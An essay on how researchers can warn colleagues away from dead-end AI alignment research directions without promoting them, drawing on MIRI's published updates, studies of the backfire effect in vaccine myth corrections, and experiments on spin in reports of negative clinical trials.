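# How to warn researchers off a dead-end direction without promoting it

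## What a warning against a research direction claims

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. People in the field have tried or thought through some directions, meaning lines of research that could take months or years, and then given them up. Researchers sometimes publish a text, or part of one, to warn colleagues away from such a direction, which is usually called a "dead end". Only some readers respond roughly as the author hoped.

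Imagine a researcher who spends four months training a small model to catch a larger model's false answers. It does no better than a crude rule that flags every long answer. She describes the work in an eleven-page post with diagrams and code, and advises others in the last paragraph not to bother. A newcomer looking for a first project finds the post and decides to work on the problem, because the post is the clearest introduction to the topic he has seen, the code runs, and the problem is plainly unsolved.

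The two people are invented, but researchers do publish write-ups like hers. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), an independent researcher who had taken a sabbatical to learn the field collected the failed projects that still seemed informative.

### Four things "dead end" can mean

An author who calls a direction a dead end may mean that it failed when somebody tried it, that it cannot work under certain assumptions, that it takes more resources than its results justify, or that it does harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and readers can't tell from "dead end" alone which one the author means.

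A report of failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method can fail when the idea is wrong or when someone carries it out badly. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) sorts failed studies into flawed attempts, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. Even a sound-looking null result, where a study did not detect the effect it looked for, may only mean that the study was too small. So the author has to rule out her own mistakes. Ball (2016) interviewed physicists about publishing failures for *No result, no problem?*. One of them, the quantum physicist Alexander Lvovsky, wanted authors to show "substantial scientific or technical reasons" for the failure. Another, Andrew Murray, thought this very hard to do, since noise, a broken part or a badly chosen measurement can all produce a null result.

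*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) asks for a clearly stated hypothesis, controlled conditions and, where possible, the release of code and failed cases so that others can verify the conclusion. This is good advice, but the code that lets a sceptic check a negative result also makes it easier for a newcomer to start work in the discouraged direction.

A claim that something cannot work needs an argument, however many experiments have failed, and that argument applies only where its assumptions hold. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave informal arguments of this kind about a series of alignment proposals. He asked whether each would survive a "sharp left turn", his name for a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. One proposal was to train a second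 system to report what the first one knows. Soares objected that the plan seemed to assume that most gains in ability come slowly, through training. Someone who expects slow gains can accept his reasoning and still keep working on the plan.

The claim that a direction would take too many resources is a comparison. It requires estimates of the resources needed, the likely yield, and what the same months of work would produce elsewhere. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), a study of AI agents that do research tasks, includes an example. An agent had to predict one person's brain-wave recordings from another's, and all three versions of a neural network it tried ran out of time. A second agent reviewed the failures, attributed them to the slow processor, and recommended plain linear regression, which passed. The three failures did not settle whether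 the network could do the task, so the question would be open again on a faster machine.

Someone who warns that a research direction is harmful claims that its success would make matters worse. They need a plausible route from the work to the damage, and a reason to think the damage would not happen anyway. In its *2018 update* (2018), MIRI worried that a good theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory had contributed to machine learning. MIRI called this outcome plausible and hard to predict, so it had a suspicion supported by a historical analogy.

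Real announcements blur these verdicts together. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about, an attempt to find new foundations for AI outside the usual training methods, had "largely failed". He meant that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow for the deadline he thought the field faced. This unusually candid verdict is mostly a judgment that the work no longer justified the time and effort. Some of the staff stayed on to try to rescue it, and the announcement did not claim that MIRI had refuted the theory.

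### Promotion and over-deterrence

Readers can get a warning wrong in two ways. One is promotion, where the warning leaves readers more inclined to pursue the direction than if they had read nothing. Promotion is related to the backfire effect, in which a correction raises belief in the false claim. A reader who already planned to try the idea, and still tries it after reading the warning, has only ignored the warning. But the post did promote the idea to the newcomer in the example, who had no plan to try it until he read the post.

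Over-deterrence occurs when readers abandon work that the warning did not cover. Suppose another reader of the same post planned to use a small model to sort training data, but drops the plan because "small models don't work". The post was about catching false answers, so she has missed its scope, meaning the methods, models, tasks and assumptions the negative finding applies to.

People report misreadings of this kind. *Part 2*, half of a critique of research culture on the forum LessWrong, lists bad interpretations that its author, an alignment researcher, had personally made. One came from arguments that designing by trial and error will fail for some AI risks, which can read as discouraging the use of empirical information in general. The researcher agreed with many of the original points and did not think the person who made them meant this. MIRI's 2020 announcement was similarly misread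 by one reader, who thought the institute was also moving most of its effort away from the sort of work it had done before 2017. MIRI answered that the older work continued and that only the directions begun in 2017 were shrinking.

These examples involve single readers, and larger claims about over-deterrence are hard to establish. In the usual story about stomach ulcers, the gastroenterologist Palmer published a large study in 1954 that found no bacteria in the human stomach, and medicine then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The discovery of *Helicobacter pylori* later showed that dropping it was a mistake. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) examined the literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found signs that researchers had already abandoned the hypothesis. If that is right, the best-known example of a negative result making a field drop a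 correct idea is wrong. Anyone who claims that a warning made a field abandon a direction, or pursue it, has to check what the field was doing before the warning.

### How a mention can recommend

Readers may take eleven pages on a failed method as a recommendation, and *Logic and Conversation* (Paul Grice, 1975) helps explain why in its account of how people convey more than they say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes being relevant and giving about as much information as the conversation requires. When a remark seems to break that assumption, they look for a belief that would make sense of it. In Grice's example, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Taken literally, the reply is favorable, but the listener concludes that the friend is the type who might steal.

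The newcomer can reason in the same way. He may think that the author, who is writing for busy colleagues, would not give them eleven pages on something worthless, so she must consider it worth their time, whatever the last paragraph says. Grice remarks that too much information can mislead, because hearers suppose there is "some particular point" in the excess. He also notes that several explanations of a remark may fit equally well. The author may have written eleven pages to make her result checkable, or to have something to show for four months of work. But a reader looking for a project will tend to settle on the explanation that gives him one. This last step is an inference from Grice's theory of conversation, which he did not test on readers of research posts.

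In Grice's account, a speaker can also cancel an implied message by adding a clause that rules it out. Soares did this at length to avoid deterring researchers too much. Before criticising anyone's plan, he said he endorsed work on other real problems besides the one he thought neglected. He doubted that interpretability, the attempt to read what goes on inside an AI system, would solve the hardest problems, but then "full-throatedly" endorsed more of it. A writer could use the same method to avoid promoting a direction, by adding a sentence near the top that explains why the text is long.

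Length is only part of it. A framing effect is a change in readers' judgement that comes from wording or order while the facts stay the same. "The detector caught 30 of 100 false answers" and "the detector missed 70 of 100" report one result, and the first sounds more like something to build on. Moving the verdict from the first paragraph to the last leaves the facts alone too. (Eleven pages in place of one is a different matter, because the longer text does contain more facts.)

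Attention can also look like approval. A warning has to name its target and usually cites it, and citation counts include complaints as well as recommendations. Europhysics News (2013) noted that institutions often treat citation counts as a measure of achievement and consider them when allocating resources and posts. Radicchi (2012), in *In science "there is no bad publicity"*, compared papers across thirteen publication outlets and found that those with published critical comments had high citation impact. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* later found no evidence that a critical letter changes a paper's citation trajectory. It also found that critics concentrate on high-impact papers, which could explain Radicchi's result even if criticism does not advertise its target.

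The same study also found that critical letters get a small fraction of the citations their targets do, and that researchers in distant fields overlook them. So a newcomer from another field is likely to find the well-cited paper and never see the letter.

### Warning compared with silence

If warnings can promote what they warn against, an author might prefer to say nothing. Whether that is wise depends on how many people would have tried the idea anyway. Here is an invented example. Ten readers would have tried it, at three months each, so silence costs 30 months. A warning stops eight of them and draws in three people who would never have thought of the idea. Five people now spend three months each, and the cost falls to 15 months. Promotion really happened, three times, and the warning still halved the waste. (The author is more likely to hear about the three than about the eight.)

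In general, if each attempt takes *c* months, and the warning stops *s* people and recruits *r*, it saves *c*(*s* − *r*) months. Over-deterrence reduces that saving. Suppose the warning saves 15 months, but two readers drop useful projects that it did not cover, each worth six months of work. The loss is 12 months, so the warning is still slightly better than none. If a third reader does the same, the loss rises to 18 months, and it would have been better not to give the warning.

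Silence also wastes less time than a warning when hardly anyone was going to try the idea, so an obscure bad idea may be best left unmentioned. If only two readers were going to try it, rather than ten, they lose six months in total without a warning. A warning that stops both of them but draws in the same three newcomers leads to nine lost months.

The arithmetic overstates the waste, because a beginner can learn a lot from three months on a failed project. It also assumes that the verdict is right. If the direction might work, some of the eight who stopped should count as losses. And if the direction does harm, months are the wrong unit, since one capable recruit could matter more than everyone the warning stopped.

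In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. It doubted that "half-confused thoughts" would help many outsiders, wanted to spend its time on research rather than exposition, and feared helping people build more powerful AI. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Some alignment writers would also withhold failures. Their argument assumes that warnings work, so that a report of a failed idea would save time for its readers, who may include people whose progress these writers would rather not speed up.

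The policy's drawbacks became visible two years later, when MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed but did not describe in any detail what it had tried. One outside critic complained that in some research areas nobody really knew what the institute had attempted or why it had not worked. Others could not check the verdict or learn from the mistakes, so they had to repeat the failures or take MIRI's word. The critic also suspected that people were keeping unusual ideas to themselves because they imagined MIRI had already tried them and never written up the result. If so, withholding results also deters too much research, without any statement of which directions failed.

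Lee argues that staying silent about failures made sense when finding a recorded failure took more effort than repeating it, but that finding one now takes less effort because language models can search enormous numbers of reports. Lee does not test this argument, and concedes that a large volume of careless failure reports could be worse than the current silence. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a venue that would accept negative results, partly so that researchers can see what others have already investigated.

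Wang ran a test with AI agents as the readers. On three new problems about the behaviour of waves, agents with no records of earlier work solved none, agents with records of earlier successes solved one, and agents with records of earlier failures solved all three. On a separate set of 38 coding tasks, trying again without a record left the pass rate at 31.6%, while a single record of the failed attempt raised it to 36.8%, or two more tasks. The numbers are small, and each record of a failure also included the reason for it and a recommendation of something else to try, so the recommendation may have helped as much as the warning. In the wave problems, the agents also had to say which records they were adopting or rejecting, and why, before each new experiment, which readers of a forum post don't have to do.

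## Vaccine leaflets that repeated the myths they corrected

Health agencies often publish leaflets that list false beliefs about a vaccine and correct them. For about a decade, influential psychologists advised against this format. They feared that a correction makes the false belief more familiar, and that readers later mistake familiarity for truth. If they were right, every warning about a research direction would risk promoting it, because the warning has to name the direction. But most later experiments contradicted their prediction.

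### Why repetition looked dangerous

The fear started from the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a statement true more readily when they have encountered it before. In a book chapter, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and three colleagues (2007) traced the effect to a 1945 study of wartime rumours, in which repetition predicted belief better than anything else. Later experiments found it with trivia and advertisements. Ease of reading has a similar effect. People were more likely to accept "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the sentence appeared in a dark blue that stood out from the background than in a light blue that did not.

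Schwarz thinks it is usually sensible to judge how popular an opinion is by how familiar it feels, because people hear common opinions more often than eccentric ones. This shortcut goes wrong when people lose track of where they heard an opinion. In one experiment, participants who read the same statement several times from the same person guessed that more people agreed with it.

Corrections are also limited by the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on a claim after accepting that it is false. A parent may agree that Mozart does nothing for a child's IQ and still play his music before an exam. According to *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017), a bare retraction typically only halves the number of times people refer to a false claim. Such a retraction still reduces error, unlike a correction that backfires.

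### One experiment and one unpublished study

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, showed health claims to 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. One was that corn chips contain twice as much fat as potato chips. Each claim stayed on the screen for five seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared. Participants saw half of the claims once and half three times, always with the label. Either half an hour or three days later, they marked the claims, mixed with new ones, as true, false or new.

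After half an hour, repetition helped. Older adults called 28% of the "false" claims true if they had seen them once, and 17% if they had seen them three times. After three days, they still got 28% wrong after one warning, but 40% wrong after three. Younger adults still benefited from repetition, with errors falling from 24% to 14%. Skurnik and his co-authors concluded that a claim still feels familiar after people forget how it was labeled, especially in old age.

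A second experiment, with 51 younger and 31 older adults, is closer to how people write up failed research. For some participants, the label appeared only at the end of a claim's third showing. Twenty minutes later, the older adults in this group called 35% of these "false" claims true, compared with 24% of those they had seen once. A post that describes a method for ten pages before saying it failed also makes the method familiar first, though people normally read a post only once.

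The experiments have two weaknesses. For ethical reasons, the researchers used only true health claims and labelled half of them "false", so some people may have answered "true" because they distrusted the label. More importantly, nobody judged the claims without having seen the labels, so the results show that three warnings did worse than one for older adults after three days, but can't show that three did worse than none. If half of the participants would have guessed "true" without a label, a 40% error rate would be an improvement.

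Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz then ran a study that did include a control group, which read no leaflet. A second group read a flu leaflet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that set "myths", such as the belief that the vaccine's side effects are worse than the flu, against facts. A third group read a version with only the facts. Right after reading the full leaflet, people called 4% of the myths true. Half an hour later, people called 15% of the myths true but only 2% of the facts false.

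Half an hour after reading the full leaflet, people had a lower opinion of flu vaccination and were less inclined to get vaccinated than people who had read no leaflet. The facts-only version still helped after the same delay. Schwarz concluded that leaving the myths out is usually safer.

Later researchers had trouble checking this. Swire and her co-authors knew the leaflet study as an unpublished manuscript summarised in Schwarz's chapter. Six years later, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, called the study the most cited report of the effect and noted that there was no preprint. Schwarz's summary gives percentages but not the number of participants.

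### How the study became a rule

In 2011 John Cook and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky wrote a short free guide for people who correct misinformation, which brought the leaflet study to a much wider audience. *The Debunking Handbook Part 2* described the experiment and concluded, "Hence the backfire effect is real." It advised communicators to avoid mentioning the myth if they could, and otherwise to state the main fact in the headline and leave the myth for later. A health agency following this advice would say that vaccinations save many lives, instead of saying that the link between vaccines and autism is a myth.

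They cited the 2005 paper for the leaflet, but it contains no leaflet. A reader who looked it up would have found an experiment on a related question and could easily have mistaken it for the source.

People also exaggerated the finding as they retold it. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a 2016 review of ways to build support for childhood vaccination, reported that after 30 minutes "most people had difficulties" telling the myths from the facts, although in Schwarz's account people had got 15% of the myths wrong. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) still cautioned that corrections which repeat a false claim, or illustrate it with anecdotes and pictures, make it easier to believe later.

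The handbook's advice was itself a warning against a common practice. Agencies that followed the advice gave up a format that later did well in tests.

### Belief compared with what?

To find a backfire effect, a researcher has to compare a person's belief some time after a correction with their belief before it, or with the belief of similar people who never saw one. Suppose a man rates a myth at 6 out of 10 for believability, drops to 2 after reading a correction, and is back up to 4 a week later. The correction has partly worn off, since his belief has doubled in that week, but he still believes the myth a third less than he did before reading it.

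The best-known figures from the leaflet study, 4% and then 15%, both come from people who had read the leaflet, so they show the correction wearing off. As Swire and colleagues point out, nobody has reported how many of the myths the control group believed. The result on attitudes did involve a comparison with the control group, so it was a real sign of backfire. But it concerned one contentious subject, and some readers may have held their views about vaccines more firmly because the leaflet challenged them. Familiarity with the myths need not have played any part.

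Comparing people's answers before and after can also mislead, because answers vary from one time to the next. In their 2023 study, Ecker and colleagues gave one group a list of vaccine myths labelled as myths and gave a control group fact sheets about avoiding medical errors. Immediately afterwards, 20% of people in each group held stronger misconceptions about vaccines than before, so the 20% in the first group is not evidence that the list backfired.

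*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) examines whether apparent backfire is linked to inconsistent answers. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, about half of the participants saw corrections of 21 false claims and the rest did not. Three weeks later, no claim had backfired more often among people who saw the correction. The claims that seemed to backfire most were the ones people answered least consistently regardless of correction, with correlations between reliability and backfire rate of −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. An earlier review by some of the same researchers had found that every reported case of familiarity backfire measured belief with a single question, which is usually less reliable than a set of several.

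An author needs the same comparison to tell whether her warning promoted a direction. If three people start on it after reading the warning, she doesn't know how many of them would have started anyway.

### Attempts to produce the effect

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) recounts that Cameron and colleagues tried the leaflet again in 2013. They tested participants' knowledge of flu vaccines before giving them one of several leaflets to read, and again a week later. All the formats reduced misconceptions. The one that set myths against facts did best, and the facts-only format, which Schwarz had recommended, did worst.

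Swire and colleagues then tried to create the conditions most likely to produce a backfire effect. In theory, the effect should be strongest when people remember the claim but forget the correction, so they used brief corrections, long delays and older readers. To avoid relying on one heated topic, they included 40 statements, half of them myths. *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect*, a plain-language account of the work on Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives the example of the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand.

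Participants rated each statement from 0 to 10 and then learned whether it was true. For half of the statements, the explanation only repeated the claim and said whether it was true. For the others, it added three or four sentences on why the claim was wrong or where it had come from. The first experiment tested 93 students immediately, after half an hour or after a week. The second tested 109 people aged 50 to 87 and added a three-week delay.

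Average belief in the myths started at about 6 in both experiments and stayed below its starting level in every condition. In the student experiment, belief rose over the week for only one of the 20 myths, the claim that cancer screening is greatly beneficial, which went from 5.04 to 5.33 after a brief correction. The researchers also asked indirect questions, in case people had learned to reject a myth but still reasoned from it, and the students' answers to these followed the same pattern.

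Familiarity still seemed to matter. Between half an hour and a week, belief in the myths gradually rose again, while belief in the facts held steady. People who have forgotten the explanation will still accept a statement they recognise, which is a mistake when the statement is a myth. Detailed explanations slowed the return of the myths, although at the longest delays they helped people aged 50 to 64 but not those over 65.

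Lewandowsky, who had helped write both the handbook and this study, said in a 2017 blog post that it was "premature" to call the handbook wrong. He took the return of the myths as a sign of a process that might still make a correction backfire when people pay little attention to it, for instance if they hear it on the radio while driving.

Another possible exception was a myth the reader had never heard. A claim gains the most familiarity the first time someone encounters it, so a correction that introduces the claim should carry the greatest risk. This case matters most for avoiding promotion of a dead-end direction, because a newcomer may first hear of the direction from a warning against it.

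In their 2020 paper, Ecker and colleagues tested the effect in three online experiments with 1,718 people. They chose claims that hardly anyone knew, including the true one that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Each correction contained only the claim, the word "FALSE" and a red cross. A week later, the researchers compared people who had seen only the corrections with people who had seen nothing. In the third experiment, participants also had something else to think about while they read, much like Lewandowsky's distracted driver. Results varied, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues note a small backfire in the first experiment, but together the three experiments gave substantial evidence against the effect.

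In *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a new edition published the same year, Lewandowsky, Cook and 20 colleagues (2020) told communicators not to hold back from correcting a myth for fear of backfire. They now recommended stating the myth once, directly before the correction, because readers revise their beliefs more easily when they see the conflict between the two. They kept a narrower piece of the old advice, that "the less said about an unknown myth the better," and gave the example of the myth that earwax dissolves concrete. Correcting a myth that nobody believes wastes effort and gives it exposure it would not otherwise get, even if the correction works on everyone who reads it.

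One published result was still in the opposite direction. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano and colleagues, 2017) had tested several ways of promoting childhood vaccination on 120 people in Italy and the UK. A week after reading myths set against facts, participants believed more strongly in vaccine side effects and in a link between vaccines and autism, and were less willing to vaccinate. A smaller study of 60 parents found much the same for both beliefs.

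Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the first of these studies in 2023 with the original leaflets and 380 adults in the UK. They replaced the original three single questions with three sets of seven, and added a group that read ten myths, each labelled as a myth, with no facts beside them. If familiarity alone could make a correction backfire, it should have done so in this group, but it did not, either immediately or seven days later.

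The leaflet that set myths against facts clearly reduced worries about side effects and belief in a link between vaccines and autism immediately after people read it. After a week, the difference from the control group was smaller and no longer passed the study's strictest statistical test. The myths-only list produced no reliable improvement at either point. None of the leaflets changed people's willingness to vaccinate. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed small effects, and that their participants may have been less sceptical of vaccines than the original Italian and British sample.

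Some psychologists still think that familiarity can make corrections backfire, but newer memory research gives this view little support. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024) tested the prediction that repeated exposure would especially harm older adults' memory. In most situations, older adults were as accurate overall as younger adults, though they were worse at remembering which topics had included a correction. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) found in an eyewitness experiment with 309 people that a warning reduced acceptance of false details, even when the warning came after those details.

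### Denials and innuendo

A denial can also leave readers with a worse impression than silence would, even before their memory fades. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues had students read newspaper headlines about people and then say what they thought of those people. Compared with a neutral headline, a headline that asked whether someone was involved in wrongdoing damaged the person's image. A headline that denied it also did some damage, though much less.

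Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, explained the effect of leading questions through the rules of conversation. Listeners assume that people have some basis for what they ask, so they treat the question as evidence. This is close to the Gricean explanation of why eleven pages on a failed method may look like a recommendation. An outsider may likewise infer from a headline calling a direction "not promising" that somebody serious thought it was promising.

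This mechanism may be real but weak. The headlines gave no reasons, and the students were judging strangers from one line. In the 2020 experiments on unfamiliar claims, people also saw a bare denial of something they had never heard of, and overall they did not come to believe it. A warning that explains its verdict gives readers much more information than those headlines or denials did.

### The advice that survived

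The advice that has held up best is to explain why the claim is wrong. In the 2017 experiments, detailed explanations worked better than just saying whether a claim was true, and among the students this advantage was largest on the indirect questions after a week. The 2023 study also supports this advice, since the leaflet with facts worked but the list of labelled myths did not work reliably.

A correction should also give readers something true to replace the false claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that a false claim often fills a gap in an explanation. Someone who believes that faulty wiring caused a fire, and then learns that it didn't, will keep thinking of the wiring until they have another explanation. They add that the replacement should explain as much as the myth did without being more complicated, which is difficult when the truth is messy.

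The effect of even a good correction fades over time. In the 2017 study, some of the effect on belief in myths had gone within a week, and older adults had lost more of it by the third week. The handbook therefore advises communicators to expect to repeat their corrections. It also advises against repeating the myth more than necessary, because repeating a claim without correcting it makes it seem truer.

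### From vaccine myths to research directions

All of these studies measured in some way whether people believed something false. A research direction is a course of action rather than a claim that can be true or false, so a reader can believe every word of a warning against it and still want to pursue it.

The failed replications make it unlikely that naming a direction will, by itself, mislead readers into believing that it works. They provide much less evidence about readers who understand the warning and are attracted to the direction anyway, like the newcomer in the earlier example, who remembered the post correctly and still took up the failed small-model detector.

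A warning could still promote the idea to some readers, because a researcher who is short of ideas may recall the small-model detector months later and forget what the author concluded. This is plausible because belief in corrected myths gradually returned in the 2017 experiments, but those experiments did not test memory for project ideas. The participants also had to answer from memory, while researchers can look things up. A sensible researcher looks for earlier attempts before spending four months on a project and may find the warning again, although many corrections do not turn up in a search.

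Researchers' expertise could make corrections more or less effective. Experts can follow detailed explanations that most leaflet readers could not, and detail made corrections last. But the illusory truth effect occurs even with claims that contradict what people already know, so knowledge gives incomplete protection. Some experts will also have built a career on the direction or on the theory behind it. Studies have not found that challenging people's worldview reliably makes corrections backfire, though the handbook says corrections may work less well in such cases.

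Experts can also use an explanation of a failure to find a fix, whereas readers of a vaccine leaflet have nothing to fix once they learn why vaccines don't cause autism. An engineer who reads that a detector failed because it had only learned to flag long answers may decide to retrain it on answers of equal length, and she might be right. The vaccine researchers could count any rise in belief in the myths as a failure because they were false, but a research warning might be wrong about the direction. A good warning should therefore stop people from repeating the failed attempt while leaving room for someone who can fix what made it fail.

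In research, the advice to supply what is true instead also has two parts, because a reader may want to know both what explains the disappointing result and what to work on for the next four months. The author could show convincingly that her detector was only measuring length and still leave the newcomer with no better idea to work on.

The ultimate aim of a research warning is to change what people work on. The vaccine studies are discouraging on this point, because in 2023 the best leaflet changed beliefs but not intentions. Other corrections have changed behaviour. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite evidence that corrections can make people less willing to spend money on dubious health products. Choosing a research project is similar in that it also means committing limited resources for an uncertain benefit, but it takes far longer and usually involves supervisors, funders and colleagues.

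None of the experiments described here used researchers as readers or asked anyone to choose a project. The participants were students, older volunteers and people recruited online. Wang's AI agents did work on research tasks, but the tasks were assigned, and the test measured whether the agents solved them.

A direct test would randomly assign researchers to receive a warning, a neutral description of the same direction, or nothing. Some weeks later, all of them would divide six months of work among a list of possible projects. If the warned group gave the discouraged direction more time than the group that received nothing, the warning would have promoted it. The group given the neutral description would help separate the effect of hearing about the direction from the effect of the verdict. The list would also need some neighbouring projects that the warning did not cover, to show whether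 it deterred researchers from those too. Finding enough people would be hard. The 2023 vaccine study could have missed small effects even with about 76 people in each group, and few alignment topics have three times that many researchers available for an experiment.

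## Trial reports of treatments that did not work

Medical researchers have run experiments closer to that one, in which experts read reports of negative results. The researchers were studying spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's main result supports. A doctor who reads that a new cancer drug is "an additional treatment option" may start prescribing it, even though the trial failed to show that it worked better than the old one.

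Trial reports suit this kind of research because readers can compare the prose with something fixed. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison. They are supposed to name one primary outcome in advance, such as the time until a tumour grows again. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if the two treatments were equally good. By convention, a result with a p-value of 0.05 or more is "nonsignificant".

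### How authors make a negative result sound positive

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron, Dutton and colleagues examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006. Seventy-two had a clearly identified primary outcome and a nonsignificant result, and two readers checked each one for spin.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
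|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text, results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was more common where reports interpreted results than where they gave numbers. It was most common in the conclusions of the abstract, and many doctors read no further than that. In 17 of the 72 reports, those conclusions discussed only the treatment's effectiveness. The researchers counted spin regardless of motive, so the figures don't measure dishonesty. A researcher who has spent years working on a drug may sincerely believe that it helped the one group of patients who seemed to improve.

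Later counts look similar. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, give a range of 47% to 71%, depending on the medical field, for abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

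Some spin techniques change only the wording, while others change which results the reader sees. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) covers 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer. Of these, 25 had spin, and 20 of those used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant difference "encouraging" or a "trend toward improvement". Twelve of the myeloma trials emphasised secondary outcomes, and six emphasised subgroups of patients. Authors may also leave out safety data or never say which outcome was the primary one.

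Selective reporting is harder to catch in alignment research than in medicine, where readers can often look up a trial's primary outcome in a registry. If the researcher with the failed detector wrote that it "performs well on short answers", a reader could not tell whether she had planned to test short answers from the start or picked them afterward because they were the only case with good results.

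*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints an abstract with spin next to a version without it. The original, from 2002, reports a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed, and the hazard ratio was 0.92 with a p-value of 0.43. The disease therefore progressed at about 92% of the comparison group's rate, a difference that chance could easily produce. The original abstract's conclusion was that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one, with results "slightly favoring" it.

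The rewritten conclusion is that the treatment "was not more effective". Both versions give the same figures for the primary outcome. The rewritten one adds that deaths were about equally common in the two groups and that the time until treatment failed did not differ significantly. It omits a secondary result that favoured the new treatment, but not significantly.

### Expert readers and spin

In 2014, Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin changes what experts think. They took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and wrote a version of each without spin. They kept the two versions within 25 words of each other in length and replaced the drug names in both with labels such as "treatment A". They then randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read one abstract with spin and 150 to read one without. These clinicians should have been hard to mislead, since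 they had published trials, run them or reviewed grant applications.

Readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports mean ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 0.07 to 1.35. So spin probably raised the ratings, perhaps only slightly, and most readers remained doubtful either way. Readers who saw spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, which suggests that they noticed something wrong, but they were more interested in reading the full article.

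Experts rated how interesting it would be to run another trial of the treatment, which is the question most relevant to a research warning. Ratings averaged 4.8 with spin and 4.2 without (p = 0.061). The trial left open whether spin makes experts want to pursue a treatment that failed. The difference is usually summarized as not significant, but the p-value implies an interval from just below zero to about 1.3, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the effect on perceived benefit.

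For *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) invented a trial comparing two fictitious drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil. In every version of the trial's abstract, Naranex improved patients' scores by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point disability scale. The p-value was either 0.04, which counts as significant, or 0.06, which does not. Some versions had no spin, while others had a favourable title, flattering subgroup results and phrases such as "much better".

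The 297 people who completed the study, mostly French health students, rated their agreement that Naranex was better from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the result was nonsignificant, the median rating was 1 without spin and 6 with it. When the result was significant, the median was 7 in both cases, so spin could not have raised it.

This agrees with the 2014 trial that spin makes a negative result look better, and the effect seems much larger. But the two scales aren't comparable, and students may be easier to sway than people who run trials. The abstracts with spin also contained subgroup results that the plain ones lacked, so their readers saw more evidence in the treatment's favour, however weak.

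Shinohara and colleagues isolated the effect of an overstated conclusion by randomly giving primary care doctors in Japan an abstract with or without one. There were 567 doctors, according to *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*. The rest of the abstract was complete and standardised, with no subgroup results. According to Jankowski and colleagues, the overstatement made no difference to how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was. Perhaps doctors judge mainly by the results when they can see them clearly. If researchers do the same, a discouraging last paragraph will do little to offset ten pages of attractive examples.

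Some readers now see only a language model's summary of an abstract. Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 models, and spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than it had raised the clinicians'. Spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. When asked, the best model could tell abstracts with spin from those without in 97% of cases, but spin still raised its ratings. Much stronger models have since replaced all 22, so the size of the effect may have changed. Suitable prompts reduced the effect even in the older models.

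### "No effect detected" and "too small to matter"

Readers of the plain, nonsignificant Naranex abstract also made a mistake. They seem to have read "no statistically significant difference" as "no difference". Their median answer was the lowest on the scale, although they could have chosen a neutral 4. The estimate favoured Naranex, and the confidence interval, from −0.08 to 2.70, only just included zero. A research warning that confuses the two risks deterring researchers more than the evidence justifies.

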